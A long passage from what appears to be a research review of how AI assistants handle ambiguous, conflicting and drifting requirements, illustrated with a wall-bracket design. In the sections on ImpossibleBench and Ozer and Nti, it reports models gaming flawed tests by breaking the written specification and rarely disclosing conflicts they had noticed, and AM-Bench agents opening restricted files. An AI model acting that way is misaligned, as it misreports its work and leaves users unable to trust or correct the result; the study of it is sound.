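Without a clear goal, agents usually failed to complete the intended task. In one case, the full brief asks for the number of lines in a file, the ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary of the file, and the version with no goal only says where the file is. An agent that wrote an excellent prose summary would fail, because the grading program still checks for the line count. The low completion rates therefore reflect both the missing information and the agents' behavior.

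An agent can leave a task unfinished without declining it or asking a question. Huang and colleagues examined 141 runs in which GLM-5.3 worked in Codex without a goal. In 112 of them, the agent left the task incomplete and broke no rule. It asked a question in 55 of those 112 runs and asked nothing in the other 57.

Ambiguity also made results less repeatable, as it did in Orchid. With an ambiguous goal, 39.7 per cent of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded at least once in three runs, but only 10.8 per cent succeeded every time. With the full brief, 85.0 per cent succeeded at least once and 67.0 per cent succeeded every time.

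Agents did more work when the context was ambiguous, processing an average of 181,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), compared with 107,000 when they had the full brief. Huang and colleagues suggest that some of this work was finding and comparing possible sources.

When constraints were missing, agents finished the work about as often as with the full brief, but every completed run broke at least one of the original constraints, so none counted as a success. This result needs some care, because an agent could fail by following its instructions. In the full brief for scheduling a meeting, the agent must not open protected profiles or validation files. The version without constraints removes this ban and tells the agent to use any such material "that appears useful", but the program still counts opening it as a violation.

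The ambiguous version is a somewhat fairer test because it still prohibits material that is clearly secret, but its tool descriptions present the restricted files as part of submitting the work. Agents complied in 46.6 per cent of runs across all tasks with ambiguous constraints.

These were office and software tasks, but the same difference could easily arise in engineering. A request for a wall bracket is visibly incomplete if it doesn't state the load. A request that states the load but omits a ban on drilling near a gas pipe looks complete, so the assistant may return a finished design with a bolt too close to the pipe.

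### Why assistants guess silently

One proposed cause is that developers train models mostly on fully specified tasks. This teaches models to produce answers, but may give them little practice in noticing when a problem has no single answer. Yang and colleagues point out that widely used programming benchmarks assume one intended interpretation of each requirement. Topcu and colleagues suggest that when a prompt contains a familiar phrase, a model reproduces the sort of statement that accompanies it in similar documents, which would account for the temperature range. Both accounts are plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Benchmarks may not resemble the training material, and none of these experiments compared models trained with and without underspecified tasks.

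Scoring could have a similar effect. Suppose a test awards one point for a correct result and nothing for anything else. A guess that has probability p of being right earns p points on average, and a question earns none, so even a guess with a 5 per cent chance is worth making. If a wrong result instead costs c points, guessing pays only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong guess loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is right more than half the time. Orchid's test of programming ability does not penalise wrong guesses or give credit for asking a question. Rodrigues and colleagues' prompt tells the model to reply with exactly one block of code, with no option to ask questions. Training or selecting models by scores like these would favour guessing. The experiments show that such scoring exists, but not how much it has influenced any model.

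An assistant may also fail to notice the gap. In AM-Bench, agents asked questions in 31.8 per cent of runs when the goal was missing, 15.6 per cent when the context was missing and 4.9 per cent when a constraint was missing. These differences are consistent with agents asking more often when a gap is easier to see, although the invitation to use restricted material may also have made questions about constraints seem unnecessary.

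When Yang and colleagues asked older models directly whether a requirement was ambiguous, the models could barely distinguish unclear requirements from clear ones. On the HumanEval+ tasks with an ambiguous word, GPT-4 flagged 78.7 per cent and Claude 3.5 flagged 97.0 per cent, but only about half of the requirements that the models flagged were actually ambiguous. The test pairs each ambiguous requirement with its clear original, so a model that flagged everything would also be right half the time.

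The best evidence concerns the harness, which Huang and colleagues varied while keeping the model the same. Across the six defective versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked a question in 47.3 per cent of runs in NullClaw and 3.0 per cent in OpenClaw, a difference that training cannot explain. The effect of the harness also depended on the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5 per cent of runs) than in OpenClaw (19.4 per cent).

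On average, agents asked for clarification in 26.6 per cent of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other harnesses. Huang and colleagues did not isolate which feature of NullClaw caused the difference. When they excluded NullClaw, the rate varied more between models than between harnesses.

### When a sensible default is enough

Guessing can reasonably be defended, because an engineer who has to answer questions about paint and corner radii may decide it would be quicker to design a bracket herself. Often she wants the assistant to choose what a competent colleague would choose.

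Some of the evidence supports this. In Orchid, the models succeeded with ambiguous wording about five sixths as often, on average, as with clear wording. They usually chose the intended reading without help. But a function's name can hint at its purpose, and the models may have remembered the original HumanEval tasks, which have been public since 2021.

Orchid also penalises some sensible defaults. Most people who asked for the product of the digits of 3526 would expect 180, and a programmer would probably write code that returns it, but the test requires 15 because the original task specified odd digits. Frequent questions also have a drawback. If the older models had asked about every requirement they flagged, roughly half their questions would have been false alarms, and the share would be higher in a set of mostly clear requirements.

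A default is easiest to defend when a convention supports it and a wrong choice takes little work to correct. No convention supports a unit cost of $383 million, and convention only partly supports a default for the L-bracket. An assistant that followed drafting convention would have matched the grader without asking, but a practising engineer read the same description differently.

Even when a good default justifies guessing, the assistant should state its guess. A note such as "40 mm overall depth, including the 8 mm wall" would let an engineer who wanted 48 mm correct the bracket before anyone made it. But an engineer could easily miss the assumption about the load direction in a list of 40. Developers have therefore written rules about which assumptions an assistant should state, which are discussed under "When to ask, and which question to ask". "How much clarifying questions improve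 the result" covers the measured benefit of asking instead.

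## What assistants do when two requirements conflict

In the earlier bracket example, the brief gives a load of 2 kN and the drawing gives 1.5 kN. A good assistant has to detect this conflict, then resolve it by choosing a figure or asking the engineer to choose. It also has to disclose the conflict by telling her that her documents disagree.

An assistant can resolve a conflict between requirements without detecting or disclosing it. If it never reads the drawing, it follows the brief without noticing the conflict. If it reads both documents, it may choose the brief's 2 kN as the safer figure and then report a finished bracket without mentioning the drawing. The bracket is the same in both cases, so experimenters need to ask the assistant directly whether it noticed the conflict, and check its closing message to see whether it disclosed it.

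Most of the evidence comes from writing tasks, mathematics and software. "How much clarifying questions improve the result" covers contradictory descriptions of CAD parts.

### Detecting a conflict without mentioning it

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether assistants notice conflicting requirements and whether they tell the user about them. The researchers took 100 requests for emails, plans, stories and similar texts, each with constraints such as content, wording, length and format. They added to each request one or more constraints that contradicted earlier ones. For example, one request asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten.

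In the detection test, a model only had to say whether a request contained a conflict, and about half of the requests did. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average F1 score, 91.5 per cent, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet with 87.3 per cent and GPT-4o with 84.9 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 67.1 per cent, barely above the roughly 66 per cent that a model would get by flagging every request. Conflicts between constraints of different types were usually harder to find. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7 per cent when both constraints were of the same type, such as two lengths, and 74.6 per cent when they were not.

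He and colleagues also gave models the conflicting requests without hinting that anything was wrong. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning them 97.5 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet disclosed conflicts most often, but in only 45 per cent of cases. This includes the 36 per cent in which it asked the user what to do and the 9 per cent in which it chose for itself and said so. Models disclosed conflicts more often when a request contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, acknowledged them in 32 per cent of responses when a request had one or two conflicts and in 64 per cent when it had five or six.

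A model that can find a contradiction when asked to look for one may still miss it while writing an email, so these results do not prove that the models detected the conflicts but did not report them.

Prompting the models to check for conflicts and ask about any they found had a large effect. GPT-4o asked about 96 of 100 requests that contained a single conflict, up from 1 without the prompt, but it also questioned 40 of 100 requests with no conflict. At these rates, if 10 of every 100 requests contained a conflict, GPT-4o would ask roughly 10 justified questions and raise 36 false alarms. Claude 3.5 Haiku raised the fewest false alarms of the four models tested, questioning 22 of the 100 requests with no conflict, and it asked about 84 of the 100 conflicting ones.

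Models were also more likely to satisfy whichever of two conflicting constraints came later. This helps when an engineer adds a correction at the end of her brief, but she may have attached two documents in no particular order.

### Plain language, formulas and examples

Engineering documents often state a rule in several forms, such as a sentence, a formula and a few sample values. *When Specifications Conflict* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures which form a model follows when two of them disagree.

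They start with two rules of the same kind that differ in some detail, for example

f₁(x) = 9x − 23 and f₂(x) = 9x − 27

Both rules are small programs, so a computer can calculate each one's output. Wang and colleagues then choose a query, an input for which the outputs differ. At x = −15, f₁ gives −158 and f₂ gives −162.

Next, each rule is written in four forms: plain language, a formula, a sentence that keeps some mathematical notation, and a list of examples. The examples never include the query, so a model can't copy the answer from them. The model is given the two rules in different forms and has to give the value at x = −15. An answer of −158 means it followed f₁, and −162 means it followed f₂. Any other answer counts as following neither.

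A single trial would not show why the model chose as it did. It might have followed the formula only because the formula came first, or because it favoured that particular rule. Each comparison therefore takes four trials, which swap both the order and the rule that each form expresses:

| Trial | Shown first | Shown second | Answer that follows the formula | Answer that follows the plain language |
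|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formula for f₁ | Plain language for f₂ | −158 | −162 |
| 2 | Plain language for f₁ | Formula for f₂ | −162 | −158 |
| 3 | Formula for f₂ | Plain language for f₁ | −162 | −158 |
| 4 | Plain language for f₂ | Formula for f₁ | −158 | −162 |

A model that always follows the formula answers −158, −162, −162 and −158. A model that always follows whatever comes first answers −158, −158, −162 and −162, which matches the formula twice and the plain language twice. A model that always chooses f₁ also matches each twice. Only a preference for the formula or the plain language moves the result away from 50 per cent.

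Wang and colleagues applied this method to 550 pairs of rules from algebra, sequences, calculus, graphs and matrices. Across all the models, and counting only the answers that matched one of the two rules, they found these preferences:

| Comparison | Answers that followed the first form |
|---|---|
| Formula or plain language | 87.45% |
| Formula or examples | 93.04% |
| Plain language or examples | 77.80% |

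Sentences that kept the notation did almost as well as bare formulas. When they conflicted with plain-language requirements, models followed them in 86.77 per cent of answers. When they conflicted with formulas, models followed the formula in only 59.67 per cent. Order had its largest effect in these cases, with 67.86 per cent of answers following whichever requirement came second.

One possible explanation is that a formula is easier to apply, because a model given a list of examples must first work out the rule. But in a separate logic test, models preferred a formula to a complete truth table in 87.96 per cent of cases, although they could have looked up the answer in the table. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the forms also differ in length and detail, which could account for part of the preference.

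Models varied widely around these averages. When examples conflicted with plain-language instructions, GPT-5.4-nano followed the examples in 55.64 per cent of its answers and Llama-3.3-70B did so in 2.98 per cent.

Which requirement an assistant follows also depends on the subject. Wang and colleagues built 166 conflicts from dosing and age limits on US drug labels, each time pairing the real limit with an altered one. Examples were again the least followed form, but the other three had no stable order. Instead, all nine models favoured the stricter limit, following it in 52 to 87 per cent of their answers. They followed the real limit in only 51 to 57 per cent, little better than chance. Choosing the stricter limit is often a reasonable precaution, like sizing the bracket for 2 kN, but it doesn't show which document is right.

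All these prompts required an answer, so the results show how models resolve a conflict but not whether they would mention it. When Wang and colleagues allowed the answer "uncertain" in the mathematical tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave it in about 6 per cent of trials and GPT-5-nano in about 17 per cent. GPT-5-nano's rate was 64 per cent when a formula conflicted with a sentence that kept the notation, but less than 2 per cent when one of the sources was a list of examples.

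### Written requirements and tests

A software test is an example that a program can check, because it pairs an input with the expected output. Wang and colleagues extended their method to programming with 67 pairs of behaviours based on short Python tasks. The two behaviours in a pair differ in one detail, such as whether a threshold is inclusive. To verify each pair, they ran a reference program for each behaviour and confirmed that it passed that behaviour's tests and failed the other's.

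Each model received documentation for one behaviour and three tests for the other, again in four trials per pair, or 268 trials per model. Hidden tests then established which behaviour its program had. Among the programs that clearly had one of the two behaviours, the share that followed the tests ranged from 16.5 per cent for Gemma-3-4B to 97.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. The share was 17.4 per cent for GPT-4.1-nano and 94.0 per cent for Kimi K3.

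Weaker models generally followed the documentation and the strongest followed the tests, with some exceptions. A team that switches to a stronger model could therefore get the opposite behaviour from the same documentation and tests. Neither choice was wrong, because the prompt did not say which source took precedence. Tests can be more precise than documentation, but they can also be out of date.

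In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) told models which took precedence when the written requirement and the tests conflicted. They altered the tests in two existing programming benchmarks so that no correct program could pass, and told models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. Any model that passed had therefore satisfied the tests instead of the written requirement.

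When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 passed the tests by violating the specification in 76 per cent of tasks that involved repairing large existing programs, but in only 2.9 per cent of self-contained programming puzzles. When the tests for the repair tasks also contradicted each other, the rate was 54 per cent for GPT-5, 50 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49 per cent for OpenAI's o3.

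The wording of the instructions could make a very large difference. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92 per cent under a looser prompt and 1 per cent under the strictest. On the repair tasks, the option to hand the problem to a person reduced GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

Some of the repair tasks were faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excludes 54 of the 348 tasks with one wrong value and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests, because the alteration had broken the test file, for example by preventing it from compiling. The original rates for repair tasks are therefore less exact than they look and could be too high or too low.

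*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) reports a later experiment with newer models. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small tasks with five tests each, and one test in each task contradicted the requirement. In one task, a function must ignore punctuation when it recognises palindromes, yet one test expects it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never broke the requirement to satisfy the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86 per cent of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent.

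In their written reasoning, those last three models identified the conflict in 95 per cent of cases, but they clearly disclosed it only 27 per cent of the time. This is stronger evidence than the detection scores from *ConInstruct*, because the models detected the conflict during the task itself.

The instructions in this experiment told the model to follow the specification, but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Ozer and Nti later added one sentence giving the specification priority, and the behaviour did not occur in any of 280 further attempts by seven models. The models may therefore have treated passing the tests as the real condition for success until the instructions ruled that out. These tasks were small, however, and one sentence may not be enough in the larger repair tasks, where GPT-5 often satisfied the tests even though Zhong and colleagues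 had told it not to.

### When several models make the same choice

An engineer who is unsure how an assistant interpreted her brief might give the same brief to other models and compare the results. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, tested how useful such a comparison is by giving Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 ten programming requests, each with one planted conflict.

One request is for a checkout function that ships orders of $50 or more for free and never lowers the amount charged when items are added. Shipping otherwise costs $4.99, so a $49.99 order comes to $54.98, while a $50.00 order comes to $50.00. No program can follow both rules without changing that fee. Sonnet let the total drop at $50, Haiku charged for shipping on some orders that should have shipped free, and Opus reduced the fee for orders just below $50.

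In the other nine tasks, all three models made the same choice. For example, one task required retrying a payment until it succeeded, but also making at most three attempts, and all three models wrote programs that stopped after three attempts. Every program passed the tests its own model had written, which numbered between 18 and 745, but broke some part of its request.

When requests were contradictory, the models could not meet every requirement, so it matters more whether they disclosed the conflict. They did so much more often than in *ConInstruct*, naming the conflict in their summaries in 25 of 30 cases. Three of the five omissions came from one task, a loyalty scheme in which a customer's tier must follow her points but must never go down. None of the models mentioned that these two rules conflict when she spends points.

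Shashank's Formal Context Protocol (FCP) adds a mechanical check. Two language models separately translate each requirement into logic. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then looks for a case where no output meets every requirement. For the checkout, it returns the two orders on either side of $50. The check found nine of the ten planted conflicts before any code existed.

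Once there is code, FCP runs it on a large set of inputs, about 1.36 million for the checkout, and reports which requirements the code breaks. Across the ten tasks, a person who trusted the models' own tests would have accepted all 33 violations, while FCP accepted three.

FCP mainly helps by giving a concrete example of the conflict and a verdict on the code, since the models usually named the conflict anyway. On 20 short problems from another benchmark, FCP did not find more defects than a model working alone. It raised a question backed by the solver for 34 of the 53 defective versions it was able to review. The same model without tools, when told to ask before coding, asked about 56 of all 60 defective versions. FCP also leaves much of the work to a person. Until someone settled the checkout conflict, it could approve only 9 of the 27 combinations of requirement and program.

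The three violations that FCP accepted all came from a gift-card task. The balance may not exceed $500, a load of $100 or more earns a $5 bonus, and the program must reject "a load that would take it over" the limit. Both translations and all three models counted the bonus towards the limit, so their programs reject a load of $495.01 on an empty card. Under a literal reading, the program must accept that load because the load alone is within the limit, but the bonus then takes the balance to $500.01, which is over it. The shared reading is sensible, but it removed the conflict without anyone asking the shop what it wanted. Another translation, based on the opposite reading, exposed the problem, though Shashank added it only after seeing the failure.

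Agreement would be strong evidence if models made their mistakes independently. Suppose a phrase has two readings and each of three models has a 70 per cent chance of choosing the intended one. If their choices are independent and all three agree, the probability that they are right is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93

If the models always choose alike because they learned the same habits, their agreement adds no evidence and the probability remains 0.70. Three models from one company are probably closer to this case. Models from different companies may help, but they aren't necessarily independent. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from different developers, yet both followed the tests more than 90 per cent of the time in the coding experiment by Wang and colleagues.

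Disagreement between two translations of a requirement is more informative than agreement, because if they mean different things, at least one must be wrong. In Shashank's study of hardware designs, pairs of translations differed 45 times and agreed 11 times, and in two of the 11 agreements both translations were wrong. In the bracket example, the engineer would notice the conflict between her brief and her drawing if one design were sized for 2 kN and another for 1.5 kN, but she would have no reason to recheck the drawing if both were sized for 2 kN.

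## Keeping to requirements over long tasks and changing instructions

Requirements can also come into conflict over time. Suppose the engineer lowers the bracket's deflection limit from 0.5 mm to 0.3 mm halfway through the job. The assistant increases the bar's height from 32 mm to 38 mm, which reduces the deflection to 0.28 mm, but it leaves the limit at 0.5 mm in the script that checks the design. When she later asks for a lighter bracket, the assistant returns the height to 32 mm. The deflection rises to 0.47 mm, which passes the script's check but exceeds the new limit.

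### Having, recalling and obeying a requirement

To keep track of a requirement, an assistant must still have it in its context, recall it, and follow it in its later work.

A requirement can disappear from the context when the harness shortens older material. For example, if a brief that includes a deflection limit is shortened to "steel wall bracket for a pump, 2 kN at 200 mm", the model can't recover the limit unless the agent reopens the original brief.

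A requirement that is still in the context can be hard for the assistant to recall. After hours of work, it may be one line among tens of thousands of tokens of solver output and tool descriptions. If the engineer has revised it, say from 0.5 mm to 0.3 mm, the context contains both values, and the assistant has to work out which one applies. Researchers test recall by asking the assistant to restate the requirement.

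An assistant can remember a limit and still break it because it prioritizes a newer goal, such as saving weight, or because it miscalculates. Researchers test whether an assistant follows a requirement by checking its work, but this can't show whether the assistant had forgotten the requirement. Only one of the studies below also tests recall, and none separately measures what information is lost in a summary.

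### Prohibitions over many turns

Requirements can be duties, such as stating the bracket's mass in every reply, or prohibitions, such as never placing a bolt near the gas pipe. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested whether models follow both equally well. In 4,416 trials, 12 models investigated a fault in a simulated web application. On the second turn (a turn is one message from the user and the assistant's reply), the model read a file containing eight formatting rules.

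Three rules required the model to begin every reply with "STATUS:", include an incident number and end with a fixed marker. The other five prohibited bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". The user kept asking the model to continue and then, at a turn between 5 and 25, asked for a long summary of the incident. A program checked that summary against all eight rules.

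Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73 per cent of its summaries at turn 5 and 20 per cent at turn 25, although it still included the incident number in every summary at turn 25. Gamage recorded results for individual rules for only four of the 12 models. The table gives the percentage of summaries that followed each rule at turn 5 and then at turn 25.

| Model | No bullet points | No code blocks | Incident number | End marker |
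|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73 → 20 | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60 → 10 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 |
| Nemotron 120B | 77 → 63 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 43 → 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. Most of the decline is in obeying the ban on bullet points, and Gemma shows no decline. All four models obeyed the other three prohibitions at least 87 per cent of the time at every depth. Nemotron got better at its duties as the conversation went on.

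The conversations peaked at roughly 35,000 tokens, well within what these models can process, so the rules were still in the context. Gamage suggests that as the text grows, it draws the model's attention away from the rules. In a second version of the experiment, the harness added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, or about 10,000 tokens. This reduced Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 from 73 to 50 per cent, and Qwen's from 60 to 10 per cent. An agent with CAD, simulation and file tools needs similar descriptions in its context.

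Another possible cause is that models imitate their own earlier replies. Every reply with an incident number gives the model an example to copy, but a reply without bullet points does not show that they are banned. Once the model has used bullet points, it can copy that mistake too. Gamage could not separate these explanations and did not ask the models to restate the rules, so they may still have been able to state the ban on bullet points while breaking it.

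### Duties at the end of a reply

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found almost the opposite pattern within single replies. Mittal gave three models 90 writing requests, each with a formatting rule such as "use all capital letters", and then added a second task to the same message. The models followed the formatting rules 86 to 89 per cent of the time when given the writing requests alone, 79 to 84 per cent with one arithmetic problem added, and 67 to 72 per cent with five.

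Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the reply. Adding one arithmetic problem reduced compliance with a rule to finish with an exact phrase by 50 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 for each of the other two models. Compliance with bans on certain words did not fall for any of the three models, and compliance with a ban on commas fell only for DeepSeek, by 11 points. Each figure is based on six writing requests, repeated with different arithmetic problems, so the sizes are rough.

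Mittal attributes the failures to the delay between reading the rule and having to act on it. The failures may also be misreadings. If a user asks for an essay that ends with a set phrase and then adds an arithmetic problem, a model could reasonably end the essay with the phrase and put the arithmetic after it. The checking program would count that as a failure because the phrase is not at the end of the reply.

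The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Models kept to bans on commas and certain words in Mittal's experiment, and to similar bans on "however" and the first person in Gamage's. Mittal did not test a ban on bullet points, which models readily use in a long incident summary. In Gamage's experiment, the end marker was also the duty Qwen met least reliably, appearing in no more than 47 per cent of its summaries at any depth.

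Another difference is that Gamage's duties applied to every reply, so the model could copy its earlier replies, whereas Mittal's applied once. Together, the results suggest that a model is more likely to break a rule if the rule opposes a strong habit or takes effect late in a reply, and if no earlier reply shows the model following it. Neither study tested this directly. The only model both used was Llama-3.3-70B, and Gamage recorded no results for individual rules with that model.

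An engineer therefore shouldn't assume that prohibitions are the requirements most at risk, or that an assistant which states the mass in every reply is still following the gas-pipe rule. Gamage acknowledges that nobody has measured whether compliance with rules that have practical consequences declines at the same rate as compliance with formatting rules.

### Recalling a rule and breaking it anyway

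Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, test recall and obedience separately. Each conversation establishes one lasting rule, such as never recommending a product over $50. The user then makes related requests without repeating the rule. After 3 to 12 turns, a judge checks whether the latest reply satisfies both the current request and the rule. If it doesn't, the researchers copy the conversation up to that point and ask the model to list its active rules. Asking in a copy avoids reminding the model of the rule in the original conversation.

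Seven models each took 125 tests. The average success rate barely fell, from 90.9 per cent at turn 3 to 90.0 per cent at turn 12. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed every test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 62.4 per cent and accounted for 47 of the 79 failures. In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could restate the rule. Excluding Gemini, this was true of 27 of the 32 failures.

Zhu and Yuan conclude that models usually remember the rules they break, but the figure of 70 probably overstates how often, because a reply also counted as a failure if it obeyed the rule but did not satisfy the current request. In a smaller check that scored obeying the rule and satisfying the request separately, 30 of 70 replies failed, and 17 of those 30 had obeyed the rule.

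The recall question was not reliable either. In the smaller check, Gemini never restated the rule, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 restated it in only one of ten attempts, although it obeyed the rule in six. In one of those six, Claude refused to state the rule it had just followed. Other reasons for caution are that GPT-5.4 was both the main judge and one of the models tested, and that the paper gives GPT-5.4-mini an overall score of 98.4 per cent although its category scores average about 89.

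A separate test of longer conversations gives cleaner evidence. It left out Gemini and used a program to check the other six models, only on rules about numbers, format and logic. Compliance was 94.4 per cent at turn 12, 95.8 per cent at turn 30 and 90.3 per cent at turn 50. At turn 50, the models restated every numerical rule correctly but obeyed only 79.2 per cent of them. All five failures involved counting something in the reply, such as words.

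Repeating the rule would not necessarily fix that kind of failure, because the model did count, but inaccurately. Similarly, an assistant that can quote the 0.3 mm limit but miscalculates the deflection needs a calculator more than a reminder of the limit.

### Requirements that arrive during the work

Software developers rarely give an agent all their requirements at the start. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder this makes the work. They took 75 programming tasks with complete briefs and gave each brief to a language model that played the user. This simulated user began with a vague request, inspected the agent's code and introduced the remaining requirements one at a time. The final tests were the same as for the complete briefs.

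With the complete brief, Opus 4.8 solved 50.7 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 48.0 per cent. When the simulated user supplied the requirements, they solved 26.7 and 24.7 per cent respectively, although they took three to four times as many steps. The average cost of an attempt by Opus rose from $5.09 to $11.80. Weaker models' scores fell less, partly because they started lower. Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 21.3 to about 19 per cent.

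GPT-5.5 then labelled the causes of 287 failed attempts, sometimes giving one attempt several labels. About a third of the labels were "forgotten requirement", another third were for technical bugs, and about 14 per cent were for misunderstandings and bad assumptions.

Here, "forgotten" means that the user stated a requirement in an earlier turn and the agent never implemented it. The agent may have overlooked it from the start rather than forgotten it. A separate label covered cases in which a new requirement led the agent to break something that had worked, as when the bracket went back to 32 mm. These cases were much less common.

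Nor does the fall from about 50 to 25 per cent measure only the effect of piecemeal requirements. In about 12 per cent of the labels, the simulated user had never mentioned a requirement that the tests enforced. With a more generic simulated user, who tended to hand over the requirements at once, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3 per cent, still about 20 points below their results with the original brief. Some of the loss may therefore come from receiving requirements second-hand, in a user's paraphrase. (The benefit of asking for missing requirements before starting is covered under "How much clarifying questions improve the result".)

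Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to real use in *SWE-Together*. They started with 11,260 recorded sessions between people and coding agents and kept the 109 they could turn into repeatable tasks. In each task, a simulated user pursues the original user's aims, but asks questions, adds requirements or redirects the agent being tested only when its work gives a reason to. Human judges who compared simulated with real users mistook the simulated one for the real one 46 per cent of the time, close to chance.

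Wu and colleagues scored how much the user had to correct each agent, counting an explicit correction as 1 and a hint that something might be wrong as 0.2. Opus 4.8 needed the least correction, averaging 1.38 per task, and succeeded in 63 per cent of its attempts. MiniMax-2.7 needed the most, averaging 2.17, and succeeded in 40 per cent. Across the seven models, those that succeeded more often tended to need less correction (a correlation of −0.92).

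Even the best agent thus needed more than one correction per task, and corrections did not guarantee success. The count covers every kind of error, so it doesn't show how many corrections concerned requirements the agent had lost track of. It also leaves out errors that the user didn't notice. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions that supplied 48 of the 109 tasks, reports that users push back against the agent's output in nearly half of all turns.

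### Lists of requirements

One remedy is to keep the requirements in a list outside the conversation and have the harness supply it again on every turn. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested such a list on 307 household tasks, such as removing the wrinkles from a suit. Each task has hidden constraints on what is available (there is no iron in the house) and on what the user will accept (no tools that produce high heat). A simulated user reveals a constraint only after the agent proposes a plan that breaks it.

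The main version has about 40 hidden constraints per task. A plan is valid if it satisfies all of them, but it succeeds only if a panel of language models also judges it feasible, physically plausible, effective and safe. GPT-5 did best of ten models, with 67.75 per cent. The models averaged about 0.8 violations per task of constraints that the user had already revealed.

Four models then repeated the tasks with a list of every revealed constraint appended to each turn. The share of valid plans typically rose by 5 to 15 per cent, but the share of successful plans rose by less than 3 per cent for three of the four models. The list can stop an agent from proposing the iron again, but it doesn't help the agent find another way to remove the wrinkles. Even without the list, 91 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's final plans were valid, but only 35 per cent were successful.

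Liu and colleagues also told models which aspects of a failed plan were weak and let them revise it up to six times. Success rose by around 10 per cent, but the share of valid plans fell by about 20 per cent for two commercial models and about 40 per cent for two open ones. While fixing these weaknesses, the models often broke constraints they had previously met. This is the clearest evidence here of a later goal displacing an earlier limit.

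Zhu and Yuan's harness put the active rule at the start of every turn, restated it as a checkable condition, and made the model try again, at most twice, if its reply broke the rule. At turn 12, this raised Gemini's success rate from 54.0 to 78.4 per cent and GPT-5.4's from 96.0 to 99.2 per cent. Repeating the rule accounted for about 62 per cent of the average gain and increased the number of tokens by 13 per cent.

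The list has to be up to date, because an outdated list is worse than no list. In another test, the user changed or withdrew the rule during the conversation. With no list, the models followed the old rule in 1 of 35 replies. With a list that still contained the old rule, they followed it in 26 of 35, and with a corrected list they never did. If the harness keeps repeating "0.5 mm" after the engineer has changed the limit to 0.3 mm, the repetition may override a correction that the assistant would otherwise have followed.

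### Reminders

A reminder is a simpler version of the same idea. Mittal put the formatting rule under a prominent heading and added a sentence at the end telling the model to follow it. Compliance rose to between 90 and 100 per cent, often higher than with no second task. But Mittal also dropped the original writing request from this version, leaving only the rule and the added task. When the added task was one arithmetic problem, the average reply was about half as long. The easier task may explain much of the improvement.

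A later experiment by Mittal gives a fairer comparison because it tested the same combinations of rules and problems with and without the reminder. On average, the reminder raised the share of replies that obeyed every rule by only 1.7 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The effect varied from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, with only 10 prompts in each condition. The number of rules mattered more. With five rules and three arithmetic problems, o4-mini obeyed every rule 32.5 per cent of the time and Llama 75 per cent. An engineering brief can easily contain more than five requirements, so a general instruction to "follow all requirements" is unlikely to be enough.

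Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at fixed intervals, before a model's compliance falls below half. Compliance with a ban on bullet points fell to that level after about 7 turns for Qwen and 11 for Mistral, though the plausible range for Mistral is 5 to 17. Gamage did not test whether repeating the rules restores compliance. Waiting until compliance is near half is also far too late for an important limit. Length in tokens predicted failures better than the number of turns, so a harness should probably time its reminders by the amount of text.

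### Limits outside the conversation

A harness can also enforce a limit without relying on the model to remember it. For the bracket, the tool that exports the finished part could calculate the deflection and block the export if it exceeds 0.3 mm. If the limit is in a file that the agent can't edit, it can't be lost in a long conversation or a bad summary. Zhu and Yuan's check of each reply works on this principle, and the checks and retries accounted for about a quarter of their average gain. None of these studies compares tool-enforced limits with reminders on an engineering task.

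Such a limit works only for requirements that a program can check, and like a list, it can be out of date. The script worked as intended but still used the old pass mark of 0.5 mm. To prevent that mistake, someone has to know that the script depends on the deflection limit.

Engineers have an established practice for this, called requirements traceability. They give each requirement an identifier and record where it came from, which parts of the design depend on it and how they will verify it. The record for the bracket's deflection limit might look like this:

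| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | R3 |
| Requirement | Deflect no more than 0.3 mm under 2 kN acting straight down, 200 mm from the wall plate |
| Source | Engineer's second message, replacing 0.5 mm in the brief |
| Reason | The pump must stay in line with a rigid pipe |
| What depends on it | Height of the bar, pass mark in the checking script, note on the drawing |
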